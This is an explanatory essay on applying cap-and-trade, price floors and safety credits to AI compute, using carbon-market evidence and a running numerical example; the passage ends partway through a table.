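# Price floors and quantity caps in tradable compute allowances and AI safety credits

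## What caps, tradable allowances and price floors are

Under cap-and-trade, a public authority decides how much of an activity to permit in a given period (the cap), issues that many allowances, and requires everyone who carries on the activity to surrender one allowance per unit. Participants can trade allowances with one another. Governments have used the method mainly against pollution. A guide from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics dates the first programmes to the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States used them to phase lead out of petrol and cut the gases that cause acid rain. *Emissions Trading* (Mehling and Gardiner, 2026) credits the idea to John Dales, who argued in 1968 that the state should cap pollution, issue tradable rights to pollute and let the market set the price. Carbon dioxide is now the main application, and the paper reports 87 carbon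 pricing instruments worldwide in 2026, including carbon taxes as well as trading schemes.

Some writers now want to treat the computing power behind artificial intelligence ("compute") in the same way. An allowance would cover a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training or running a model. Under a related idea, developers would have to hold safety credits, which are certificates that a firm earns through verified safety work.

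A price floor is any rule meant to keep the price of an allowance or credit, or the total cost of using one more unit, from falling below a set level. The question here is whether such a rule changes anything when a cap already limits the total quantity. The AI schemes are proposals, so most of the evidence on floors has to come from carbon markets and laboratory experiments.

### Why anyone would put a price on compute or on safety work

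The economic case begins with costs that a developer imposes on other people and does not pay. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe AI risk as a market failure of this kind. The textbook remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is to make the firm pay for the harm. (Tomei and colleagues themselves put their hopes in insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence rather than in allowances.)

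AI risk cannot be measured directly, so a scheme has to use a countable proxy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute might be a suitable one: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, it can be quantified, and its supply chain is concentrated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that a general-purpose model's training compute correlates with its capabilities and hence with its risks. According to the paper, this correlation is the most important argument for using compute as a measure, and perhaps also the most controversial. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable compute permits but warns that "Compute is not harm". The benefit of pricing compute is therefore limited by how closely compute tracks risk.

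Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mostly want efficiency, meaning less energy use and more room for universities and small companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are instead concerned with AI systems that automate AI research. If that automation crosses a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research towards work that makes further automation safer. This does not require allowances, and the wider political debate has also focused mostly on other measures. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible legislation in November 2026. The measures listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful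 new model could help to build its successor, but not tradable allowances.

### How a fixed number of allowances produces a price

The webinar at which Mehling and Gardiner spoke also included a small trading game. Three companies can each make up to five units of a product that sells for $10 a unit, and each unit emits one ton of carbon dioxide. Preventing a ton of emissions costs the first company $3, the second $7 and the third $14. If the government orders all three to prevent all their emissions, the first company earns $35, the second earns $15 and the third shuts down. In the trading version, each company receives two free allowances and can buy or sell more at $5. The first company still prevents all five tons, because $3 is less than $5, and sells its two allowances, so it earns $45. The other two each use their free allowances, buy three more and earn $35.

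That comparison makes trading look better than it should, because the strict order eliminated 15 tons and the trading round only five. The game does fairly show that, under trading, the company that can cut emissions most cheaply makes the cuts, and no official has to find out which company that is.

The organisers gave the players the $5 price. In a real scheme, trading sets the price, and LSE gives the standard account of how this happens. If firms offer more allowances than others want to buy at the going price, the price drops, and some firms then decide to emit more and sell less. The price settles only when the number of allowances on offer equals the number that other firms want, and this is called the clearing price. Each firm compares the price with what one more unit of the activity is worth to it, and buys or sells until the two match. The clearing price therefore equals the value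 of the last unit in use.

Bornstein and Bedi work this through for a single AI company. In their model, using *x* FLOP leaves the company with a loss in performance of *x*^(−*k*), where *k* is a positive constant, so more computation means a better service but with shrinking gains. Each FLOP costs *a* to run. With no scheme in place, the company does best at

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

Once it can buy or sell the right to a FLOP at price *b*, its best choice becomes

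*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

If *k* = 1 and the right to run a FLOP costs three times as much as running it, use falls by half. The company's own free allocation is not in the second formula. It determines how much the company buys or sells, and hence how rich it is, but not how much it computes, because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. Bornstein and Bedi, like the organisers of the game, take *b* as given. Explaining how a cap produces *b* requires looking at all the developers together.

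### A running example

Suppose that one allowance covers 10^25 FLOP and that the authority sets the cap at 120 allowances a year, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in all. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and their scale is not realistic. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that training a state-of-the-art model takes close to 10^27 FLOP, so one such run would use about 100 of the 120 allowances.

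We can rank every use that developers might make of an allowance from the most valuable to the least. In a year of high demand, the *Q*th use is worth 20 − 0.1*Q* million dollars, so the 50th use is worth $15m and the 100th is worth $10m. In a year of low demand, the *Q*th use is worth 14 − 0.1*Q* million dollars. Each kind of year is equally likely. "Worth" here means what a developer would pay for permission alone, after it has covered its chips and electricity. An allowance doesn't include computing power, which developers rent or buy in a separate market. Exchanges are now planning futures contracts for that market, as Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes.

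Turning the two formulas round gives the number of allowances that developers want at each price.

| Price of an allowance | Wanted when demand is high | Wanted when demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 200 | 140 |
| $2m | 180 | 120 |
| $5m | 150 | 90 |
| $8m | 120 | 60 |
| $10m | 100 | 40 |

With high demand, the market clears at 20 − 0.1 × 120 = $8m. At $10m, developers would want only 100 allowances, and holders of the other 20 would undercut one another. At $5m, developers would want 150, which is 30 more than exist, and would bid the price up. With low demand, the same reasoning gives 14 − 0.1 × 120 = $2m. The price is four times as high in the high-demand year as in the low-demand year, but developers use 120 allowances in both.

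The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions* explains that cap-and-trade sets a known limit and leaves the price to supply and demand, whereas a tax sets the charge and leaves the quantity unknown. If the authority dropped the cap and charged $5m per 10^25 FLOP, developers would use 150 units in a high year and 90 in a low one. Average use would still be 120 units and the average price would still be $5m, which is also the trial floor in this example. But an authority that worries about the total in any single year would not regard the two policies as the same.

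### Allowances and credits

In a credit scheme, firms create the tradable units themselves, whereas the authority creates every allowance in the schemes described so far. Buckley (2004), in *Implications of Alternative Emission Trading Plans*, describes the common form, baseline-and-credit, in which a firm earns credits for emissions below its baseline. Applied to compute, a developer with a baseline of ten units earns three credits if it uses seven and has to buy two if it uses twelve. If a new developer enters with its own baseline of ten, the permitted total rises by ten. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that total emissions can keep rising under a credit programme in a growing industry, and that the number of credits has no limit in principle.

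The OECD's *Emissions trading systems* (2025) notes, however, that if the authority fixes every baseline in advance, the baselines add up to a cap, as they do in Tokyo's scheme. If the baselines rise and fall with production, there is no fixed total. China's national scheme works this way, and largely because of its size, 70% of the emissions under any trading system in 2023 fell under systems without a fixed total. A trading system may therefore have no cap, so anyone assessing an AI proposal has to check for one.

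Safety credits are even less like a cap. The authority would require each developer to hold credits in a set proportion to its activity, but the supply would depend on how much safety work firms found worthwhile to do and have verified. A higher price leads firms to produce more credits, which cannot happen with allowances under a fixed cap, but it also brings in doubtful credits. Carbon schemes try to exclude these with a test that the OECD calls additionality, under which an activity should earn credits only if it would not have happened without them. A developer that earns credits for evaluations it would have run anyway adds to the supply of credits without improving safety. A minimum price for credits therefore affects the amount of safety work, and it needs separate treatment from a minimum price for allowances.

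### What a cap leaves for a floor to do

C2ES, an American climate policy institute, writes in *Market-Based Strategies* that "the government establishes the environmental goal (the cap), but the market sets the price." If a fixed cap puts 120 allowances in circulation and developers use all 120, a rule about the price would seem only to make somebody pay more for the same result.

Yet designers of carbon markets keep including such rules, and the rules are often in force. California has an auction reserve price, the lowest bid the authority will accept. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, finds that this reserve price is binding in most of the state's auctions, with bids clearing close to it. One reason for having a floor is to prevent a crash like the one in the European Union's carbon market, which launched in 2005 and, Christoph recalls, gave out too many permits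 in its early years. A low price also weakens the incentive the scheme was meant to create. Christoph's own proposal would require fewer permits from a developer with stronger safeguards. If better safeguards save a developer ten allowances, the same safeguards are worth $80m to it in the high year of the example but only $20m in the low year.

A cap is an upper limit, so the total can fall below it. In the first phase of the Acid Rain Program, the American market in sulphur dioxide allowances, the EPA reports that emissions were nearly 30% below what the allowances permitted. The firms saved the unused allowances for later, so the gap was partly a matter of timing. Allowances can also be removed permanently. The Offset Guide's *Understanding Carbon Credits* notes that anyone who buys allowances and retires them is effectively "tightening the cap". A price floor can do the same on a larger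 scale. Suppose the authority refuses to sell allowances for less than $5m. In the low year, developers want only 90 at that price, so 30 allowances go unused and total computation is 3 × 10^26 FLOP below the cap. In the high year, the market price is already $8m, so the floor has no effect.

A floor cannot raise the value of the last unit while leaving use at the cap. If developers still use all 120 allowances in a year of low demand, the 120th is worth $2m to whoever uses it, because that value depends on how many units are in use, not on any price the authority announces. A developer might nominally pay $5m and get $3m back in some other form, or the scheme might move money from developers to the treasury, but neither would change the value of one more unit of compute. To raise that value to $5m in such a year, the authority has to accept 90 allowances' worth of computation instead of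 120.

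## Defining a compute allowance and fixing the total

In the running example, each allowance covers 10^25 FLOP and the cap is 120 allowances. A real authority would have to decide which computation counts towards the 10^25 FLOP, who measures it, and how to treat a developer that rearranges its work to need fewer allowances. It would have to make these decisions before choosing a price floor, because the floor affects only the computation that the scheme covers.

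### Training, research or inference

Training a model and running it for users, which is called inference, both use a great deal of compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day at roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP each. Over a year that is 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 73 allowances in the running example, which is not far below their figure for one state-of-the-art training run.

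A safety scheme would most naturally cover training, because that is where a model gets most of its capabilities, but the final training run is a small part of the computation behind a model. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts it at about 10% of a company's research and development (R&D) compute, relying mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and other research, where felipecalerof argues most algorithmic progress happens. A developer whose final run takes ten allowances would therefore need about 100 if the scheme covered all of its research. The wider definition gives the authority more control over the speed of research, but it also creates more borderline cases, such as an internal AI system that might both write training code and help the finance department. felipecalerof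 would count any computation that the company controls and whose outputs benefit its R&D.

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal covers only inference. They fear that a cap on training would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research, and they point out that inference generates much of the industry's revenue and plays an outsized role in its emissions. Covering only inference suits a scheme for saving energy, but it would do little about dangerous capabilities, because a developer could train any model without an allowance.

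Another option is to cover all computing. This would make metering simpler, since the authority would need to know how much a chip had computed but not why. But a frontier training run and a hospital's chatbot would then compete for the same 120 allowances.

### The size threshold

Most proposals exempt small training runs. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, trace the first legal threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump later revoked the order. California's Senate Bill 1047 used the same number and, in its final form, added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Pistillo and colleagues see a threshold as a filter for identifying which models a regulator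 should examine more closely.

In an allowance scheme, the threshold also determines who pays. Suppose it is 10^25 FLOP, and any run above it needs allowances for all its computation. In a year of high demand, crossing the threshold would add about $8m to the cost of a run, so developers near it will shrink their runs. The authority could avoid this jump by charging only for the FLOP above the threshold, but then every separate run needs no allowances for its first 10^25 FLOP, which rewards developers for dividing their work into more runs. Under either rule, the 120 allowances limit covered compute to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, but total compute can be higher because computation below the threshold is outside the cap.

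### Who reports, and in what unit

Developers know the purpose of each run, and chip owners know how heavily their chips were used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes collecting information from both. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, companies would report large data centres, and auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised usage reports. Belfield also describes how an auditor could test the reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. This test shows the auditor whether the chip is in use without revealing the content of the work.

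Anthony Aguirre's *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025) would make the hardware's custodian primarily responsible for reporting the total computation performed on it. Christoph expects to rely on the records of cloud providers, which already track usage by the GPU-hour (one hour of work by one AI chip). Random audits and escalating penalties would back up these records, to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

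Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires an assumption about each chip's speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which implies about 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip. Bornstein and Bedi give the same chip a maximum of 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The figures probably differ because only the first includes the chip's special circuits for multiplying matrices. If the authority calculated FLOP from billed GPU-hours, it would require nearly eight times as many allowances using the first figure as using the second. The rules therefore have to specify the type of arithmetic and the share of its maximum speed that a chip is assumed to reach.

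### Adding split runs together

Christoph lists workload splitting among the problems his proposal leaves open. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten allowances, which cost $80m in a high-demand year. But if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the authority looks at each job separately, a developer can divide the run into eleven jobs of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and pay nothing.

Instead of stopping and restarting one run, the developer can fine-tune a model that someone else trained, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Senate Bill 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10m.

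Aguirre's method is more general. It traces back from a model's output through every computation that could have changed it, including preparing the data and training any model that generated the data. The tracing stops where a person made a significant change to the input. A fine-tuned model's count therefore includes the compute of its base model, and a distilled model's count includes that of its larger teacher. Trials that people examine and discard do not count, whereas felipecalerof would count failed runs as well. The rules differ because Aguirre wants to measure how much computation went into one model, while felipecalerof wants to limit how much a company experiments.

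Aguirre designed his method for a prohibition, and a trading scheme that used it unchanged would overcharge developers. If a developer uses 50 units of compute to train a base model and one more unit for each of three fine-tuned versions, it has used 53 units. But each version's traced total is 51, because it includes the base model's 50 units, so the totals for all four models add up to 203. A sensible rule would use the traced total to decide whether a run needs allowances, and then require them only for the new computation.

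Tracing computation through models doesn't detect a company that splits itself into separate entities. felipecalerof notes that company-level limits encourage such splits, and that the authority would have to add up the compute of related entities. Contracts between unrelated firms are harder to address. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, considers a developer that lets an outside company generate training data and then takes the data back. It proposes that developers agree not to buy any AI-generated data.

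If the scheme exempts inference, a developer can also label research as inference. felipecalerof suggests checking the developer's claims by subtracting its inference compute from all the compute it owns, but this works only if the developer reports its inference honestly. The post therefore adds a cap on individual training runs, because a very large run is harder to disguise.

### Selling allowances or giving them away

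If the authority auctions all 120 allowances at the clearing price, it raises $960m in a high-demand year and $240m in a low-demand year. Christoph would spend the money on audits, evaluation infrastructure and safety work in countries that lack them. Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away, because they expect companies that have to buy allowances to relocate. Free allocation also weakens an auction reserve price, because that price applies only to the allowances the authority sells.

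The simplest way to give allowances away is grandfathering. Each company receives *A* = *γ* × *H*, where *H* is its past use and *γ* is a fraction below one. If a company used 50 units in the base period and *γ* is 0.9, it receives 45 allowances. A new company has no past use and receives none. As long as the base period is over and stays fixed, the free allowances don't affect how much anyone computes. But if the authority keeps moving it forward, companies can get more free allowances later by computing more now.

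### Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference

Bornstein and Bedi published their proposal in January 2026 and revised it in May. (*We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, a position paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same proposal in nearly the same words.) Their allowances are units of electrical power rather than FLOP, and each company receives

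*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

Here *O* is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses. *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. *C* is an adjustment, which the authority could set below one for a company that burns fossil fuels or broke the rules in the previous year. If a company needs *E* watts per FLOP, its allowances *A* let it perform *F* = *A*/*E* FLOP. With *C* = 1, a company that uses 10 units of computation and exactly meets the benchmark receives enough allowances for 10 units. If it needs 20% less power than the benchmark, it receives enough for 12.5 and can sell the surplus.

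Their main result, the pair of formulas for a company's best choice of computation, comes from maximising its payoff. Without a scheme, the payoff is

*u* = −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*,

where *x*^(−*k*) is again the loss in performance and *a* the cost of each FLOP. Setting the derivative to zero gives *k**x*^(−(*k*+1)) = *a*, and hence *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

With the scheme, the company can sell *y* FLOP's worth of permission at price *b*, where a negative *y* means buying. It cannot use and sell more than it holds, so *x* + *y* ≤ *F*. Since permission has a positive price, the company leaves none of it idle, and *y* = *F* − *x*. Its payoff becomes

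*u* = −*x*^(−*k*) − (*a* + *b*)*x* + *bF*.

If *F* is a fixed number, the last term drops out of the derivative and the best choice is *x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, use falls from √100 = 10 to √50 ≈ 7.07. If *F* is 10, the company sells the remaining 2.93 and its payoff rises from −0.2 to −0.183.

The algebra is right, but it takes the price as given. Imagine a market of identical companies that each receive permission for 10 FLOP. At *b* = 0.01, each wants to sell 2.93 and none wants to buy. The price falls to zero, and they all use 10, as they did without the scheme. For the market to clear at 0.01, the authority would have to give each company only 7.07. The cut in computation therefore comes from the number of allowances, which the theorem does not specify. The theorem shows only that a company uses less if permission has a positive price.

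The allocation formula makes this worse, because *O* grows when the company computes more. Suppose allocation follows use within the same year, and write *r* for *BC*/*E*. Then *F* = *rx* is no longer a constant, and the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)))^(1/(*k*+1)).

A company that exactly meets the benchmark has *r* = 1, so the price *b* disappears from the formula and the company goes back to using 10. The efficient company in the earlier example, with *r* = 1.25, uses 11.5, more than it would with no scheme. Bornstein and Bedi cite a two-year rolling average in the European carbon market as a model for measuring output. That kind of delay would weaken the effect but not remove it.

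The scheme still rewards a company for using less electricity per FLOP, which is much of what Bornstein and Bedi want, but it does not fix the total number of allowances. If every company doubles its computation while the benchmark stays the same, the authority hands out twice as many. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and bring total FLOP down with it, but if *B* and *E* fall by the same proportion, *F* does not change. The authority could turn the scheme into a cap by fixing the total first and using the formula only to divide it. A company with a tenth of the benchmarked output would then receive 12 of the 120 allowances, however much the industry grew.

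### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph's proposal, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, starts from a fixed total. The regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and then caps the compute available for them. Independent evaluations determine a risk weight that can raise or lower the number of allowances a developer needs per unit of compute, with a discount for stronger safeguards.

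Christoph doesn't suggest any numerical weights, so those below are invented. A run of *q* units with weight *w* requires *w* × *q* allowances, and the cap limits the total across all runs to 120 allowances. The table shows what happens in the running example if every run has the same weight.

| Risk weight | Units of compute that 120 allowances permit | Allowance price, high demand | Allowance price, low demand |
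|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 120 | $8m | $2m |
| 1.5 | 80 | $8m | $4m |

The cap limits weighted compute, so the amount of raw compute it allows depends on the weights and can be as high as 240 units. At a weight of 1.5, developers use 80 units in the high-demand year. The last unit is worth $12m and requires one and a half allowances, so each allowance is worth $8m. At a weight of 0.5, developers could use 240 units but want only 200, even when allowances are free. The allowances are then worth nothing, so the discount that persuaded developers to improve their safeguards is worth nothing too. To keep raw compute at 120 units as the weights fall to 0.5, the authority has to reduce the cap to 60 allowances.

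Weights also make the price floor per unit of compute differ between developers. A floor of $5m per allowance comes to $2.5m per unit for the developer with a weight of 0.5 and $7.5m for the developer with a weight of 1.5.

The extra compute is a fault only if the weights are inaccurate. If a unit at weight 1.5 is three times as dangerous as a unit at weight 0.5, then 80 units of the first carry as much risk as 240 of the second, and the authority is capping risk as it intends. If the evaluators are wrong, it has allowed three times as much compute for no gain in safety. There are reasons to expect errors. A developer needs its allowances before or during training, but Belfield points out that people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. The first weight would therefore have to rest on the developer's safeguards and earlier models, and be corrected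 later. AI Futures Project, which proposes third-party risk assessments for a different kind of rule, expects companies to pressure the assessors to judge their systems safe. With allowances at $8m, lowering the weight on a 100-unit run from 1 to 0.5 would save a developer $400m.

Christoph compares risk weights to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and accepts that they would bring the same disputes over measurement, gaming and enforcement. The authority could guard against these problems by setting a second limit on raw compute, for example 150 units. The weights could then change who computes and at what cost, but the total would stay within a range the authority chose.

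### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Risk weights partly answer felipecalerof's objection to cap-and-trade for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so it doesn't matter who ends up with the permit. But a FLOP used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used by an ordinary start-up. Trading moves compute to whoever will pay the most for it, and felipecalerof concedes that the highest bidders may be those who bring the highest risk. In that case, an unweighted cap would hold total compute steady while trading concentrated it in the most dangerous uses.

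The harm per FLOP also changes over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide will still be a ton in ten years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The rate may have changed since, as the estimate predates the current generation of models. If it holds, a FLOP will achieve as much as 2.8 of today's FLOPs after one year and eight after two.

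In the running example, after two years the 120 allowances let developers do what would have taken 960 allowances at the start. The trial floor of $5m per allowance then adds only $0.625m to the cost of a capability that once needed a whole allowance. A fixed cap and a fixed floor therefore both loosen over time. To stay as strict as they were, the cap would have to fall to 15 allowances and the floor would have to rise to $40m per allowance.

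The effect on the market price is harder to predict. If developers wanted no more capability than before, they would need at most 25 allowances even in a high-demand year, and the price would drop to zero. But cheaper capability may lead them to want much more of it, and each FLOP is worth more when it accomplishes more. Past efficiency gains have not led developers to use less compute. Pistillo and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown every year.

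A cap may also speed up the efficiency gains that make it less restrictive. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, such as activating only part of a model at a time. One company's history is weak evidence for this, but the incentive is clear, since a developer that cannot buy more FLOP has a strong reason to get more out of each.

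An authority can respond by lowering the cap each year, but this can create what felipecalerof calls an "overhang", a gap between what developers may do and what they could do. As algorithms and chips improve under a restriction, breaking the limit gets cheaper and the reward for breaking it grows. A sudden end to the restriction would release several years of progress at once. felipecalerof prefers a cap that rises at a controlled rate. Such a cap could still mean fewer allowances each year if the authority wants capability to grow more slowly than algorithms improve.

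The draft international agreement includes a separate article restricting research into algorithms, to slow their improvement. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the compute limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can show that their systems are safe.

### Limits without trading

Compute-cap treaties mostly limit the size of each training run, not total compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a level above which training is prohibited. These levels range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, or from a tenth of an allowance to 100 allowances in the running example. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would likewise stop any training run beyond a critical threshold.

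The draft agreement sets some of the stricter limits. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires monitoring of runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards. It also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. It doesn't cap the number of runs, so somebody could still carry out a thousand permitted ones. Under a cap of 120 allowances, by contrast, a single developer could buy them all and use them on one run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the danger lies in the largest model, a limit on each run protects against it directly, while a tradable total does not. An authority could use both, allowing trade only for runs below a maximum size.

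Limits on hardware are another option. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule with import quotas for advanced AI chips. The quotas did not apply to close allies. Most other countries could import chips with the combined performance of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, with various exceptions, and could not trade their quotas. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, or 160 allowances' worth, so one country's quota would exceed the whole cap in the running example. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a coarser limit, an agreement between the United States and China on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build.

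The 2026 debate on pacing AI development has produced more non-tradable limits. After more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, AI Futures Project suggested requiring each company to use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. Because these limits are shares, a company that doubles its chips also doubles the compute it may use on capabilities. In a post, felipecalerof proposes a fixed annual cap on each company's R&D compute, with a progressive tax just below the cap and a higher cap for companies whose safety plans win approval. He or she concedes that company caps would bind only the leaders and let their followers catch up. Under tradable allowances, a leader could raise its limit by buying allowances from a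 follower.

The most detailed 2026 proposal for tradable permits also concerns hardware. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the participating countries limit their production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year and issue tradable permits for it. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing hardware equivalent to 5 billion H100s. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000, which the reviewer considers too low. The review gives no price for compute. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan limits growth to one doubling a year, but they may mean the whole economy rather than chip production.

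Unlike an allowance, a permit to produce a chip is a one-time purchase, and the buyer can then run the chip for years. A minimum price therefore raises the cost of expanding but not the cost of using one more FLOP on an existing chip. The scheme also has to decide which chips count. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A leaves consumer hardware alone at first. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, the plan would bring consumer chips into cap-and-trade or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could use them to train AI.

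The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate because there is no obvious way to divide the total between countries. Per-capita limits would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has.

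## Checking whether a floor changes compute use or only prices

A price floor can reduce total computation, or it can change only what developers pay, who receives the money and which developers do the computing. These effects are easy to separate in the running example because it covers one year and one country, and allowances expire when the year ends. Developers therefore cannot save allowances for a year when prices are higher, and nobody abroad can use the ones they leave unused. Without a floor, developers use all 120 allowances, and each costs $8m when demand is high and $2m when it is low.

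### A floor below the clearing price

Suppose the authority auctions all 120 allowances with a reserve price of $5m and demand is high. Each bid consists of a price and a number of allowances. The authority rejects bids under $5m, fills the others from the highest down until the allowances run out, and charges all the winners the lowest winning price. If developers bid what each allowance is worth to them, the 120th allowance goes to a bid of $8m. The bids under $5m would have lost anyway, so the authority still sells 120 allowances and raises $960m. A reserve price of $1m also has no effect when demand is low, because the 120th allowance then goes to a bid of $2m.

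This result depends on competitive bidding. A few large developers might bid for fewer allowances than they want in order to push the price down, and a reserve price would limit how far they could push it.

*Price Floors for Emissions Trading* (Wood and Jotzo 2009, later updated) describes allowance sales in March 2010 by the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market covering a group of north-eastern US states. RGGI sold about 40 million allowances for the current period at $2.07 each and about 2 million for the next period at $1.86, the reserve price. The reserve could have affected only the smaller sale.

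### A reserve price above the clearing price

When demand is low, the $5m reserve price cuts computation to 90 units, and the authority withholds 30 allowances. Its revenue rises from $240m to $450m, because it sells a quarter fewer allowances at two and a half times the price.

The 30 missing units would have been worth between $2m and $5m each to developers, or $105m in total. Developers also pay the authority $210m more than before, so they are $315m worse off. Because the $210m is a transfer, the real cost of the policy is $105m. The public gains overall only if the harm avoided is worth more than that, or more than $3.5m per missing unit on average.

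A rise in revenue does not measure how much the floor has reduced computation. At a reserve price of $12m, the authority would sell only 20 allowances and raise $240m, the same amount it raised with no floor.

The figure of 90 also depends on the authority auctioning every allowance. If it gave away 100 and auctioned 20, the free ones would trade at $4m and nobody would bid $5m for the other 20, so developers would use 100. Wood and Jotzo describe this outcome, in which the market price is below the reserve but above what it would be without one.

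California and Quebec's joint carbon market had an auction of this kind in May 2025. S&P Global's *California-Quebec carbon auction clears at floor price for first time since 2020* (2025) reports that the auction cleared at the minimum price of $25.87 and some allowances went unsold. Allowances were trading privately at $25.99 the day the results came out, close to the auction minimum. The unsold allowances alone don't prove that emissions fell, since firms may have had saved allowances from earlier years and the authorities may offer the unsold ones again.

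No auction in that market had cleared at the minimum since August 2020. The CFA Institute found that the reserve price is binding in most of California's auctions, but it seems to have counted auctions that cleared only near the minimum, or to have relied on earlier years. If an auction clears even slightly above the reserve price, the authority has sold every allowance it offered, so the reserve price has not reduced supply. *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve* likewise states that a reserve price achieves the desired minimum price by reducing the number of allowances.

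### A fee on top of the allowance

The authority could instead charge developers a fixed fee for each unit of compute, in addition to requiring an allowance. A $1m fee would leave compute use unchanged, because the allowance price would fall from $2m to $1m. If the allowance price stayed at $2m, each unit would cost $3m in total, and developers would want only 110 units when there are 120 allowances. Holders of the spare allowances would undercut one another until a unit again cost $2m in total and developers used all 120.

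Fankhauser, Hepburn and Park (2011), in *Combining multiple climate policy instruments*, derive this result for a carbon tax. Each of *n* identical firms would emit *e*₀ if emissions were free, and it costs the firm *c*(*e*₀ − *e*) to cut its emissions to *e*. The firm also pays a tax *t* and an allowance price *p* on every ton it still emits, so it chooses *e* to minimise

*c*(*e*₀ − *e*) + *te* + *pe*.

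It cuts emissions until the cost of cutting one more ton equals the tax and the allowance price together:

*c*′(*e*₀ − *e*) = *t* + *p*.

Only the sum *t* + *p* appears in this condition, so a firm reacts to a higher tax exactly as it would to a higher allowance price. Each reduces its emissions by 1/*c*″ for every extra euro. If the tax changes by d*t* and the allowance price by d*p*, total emissions change by

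d*E* = −(*n*/*c*″)(d*t* + d*p*).

A cap that firms use in full keeps total emissions constant. Setting d*E* to zero gives d*p*/d*t* = −1, so the allowance price falls by one euro for every euro of tax.

Wood and Jotzo reach the same conclusion for a closed scheme, one without foreign trading, saving or borrowing. They write the allowance price as the marginal cost of cutting emissions minus the fee. They say that a fixed cap sets that marginal cost "irrespective of the pricing mechanisms applied", so the fee does not change the effective carbon price.

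The argument assumes that emissions stay at the cap. In the running example, the 120th unit is worth $2m in a year of low demand, so the formula gives an allowance price of $2m minus the fee, *t*. A $5m fee would make the price minus $3m. But holders would not pay people to take allowances they could throw away, so the price stops at zero. Once the fee exceeds $2m, raising it further reduces computation.

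| Fee per unit | Allowance price | Total cost of one more unit | Units used, low demand | Revenue from fee and full auction |
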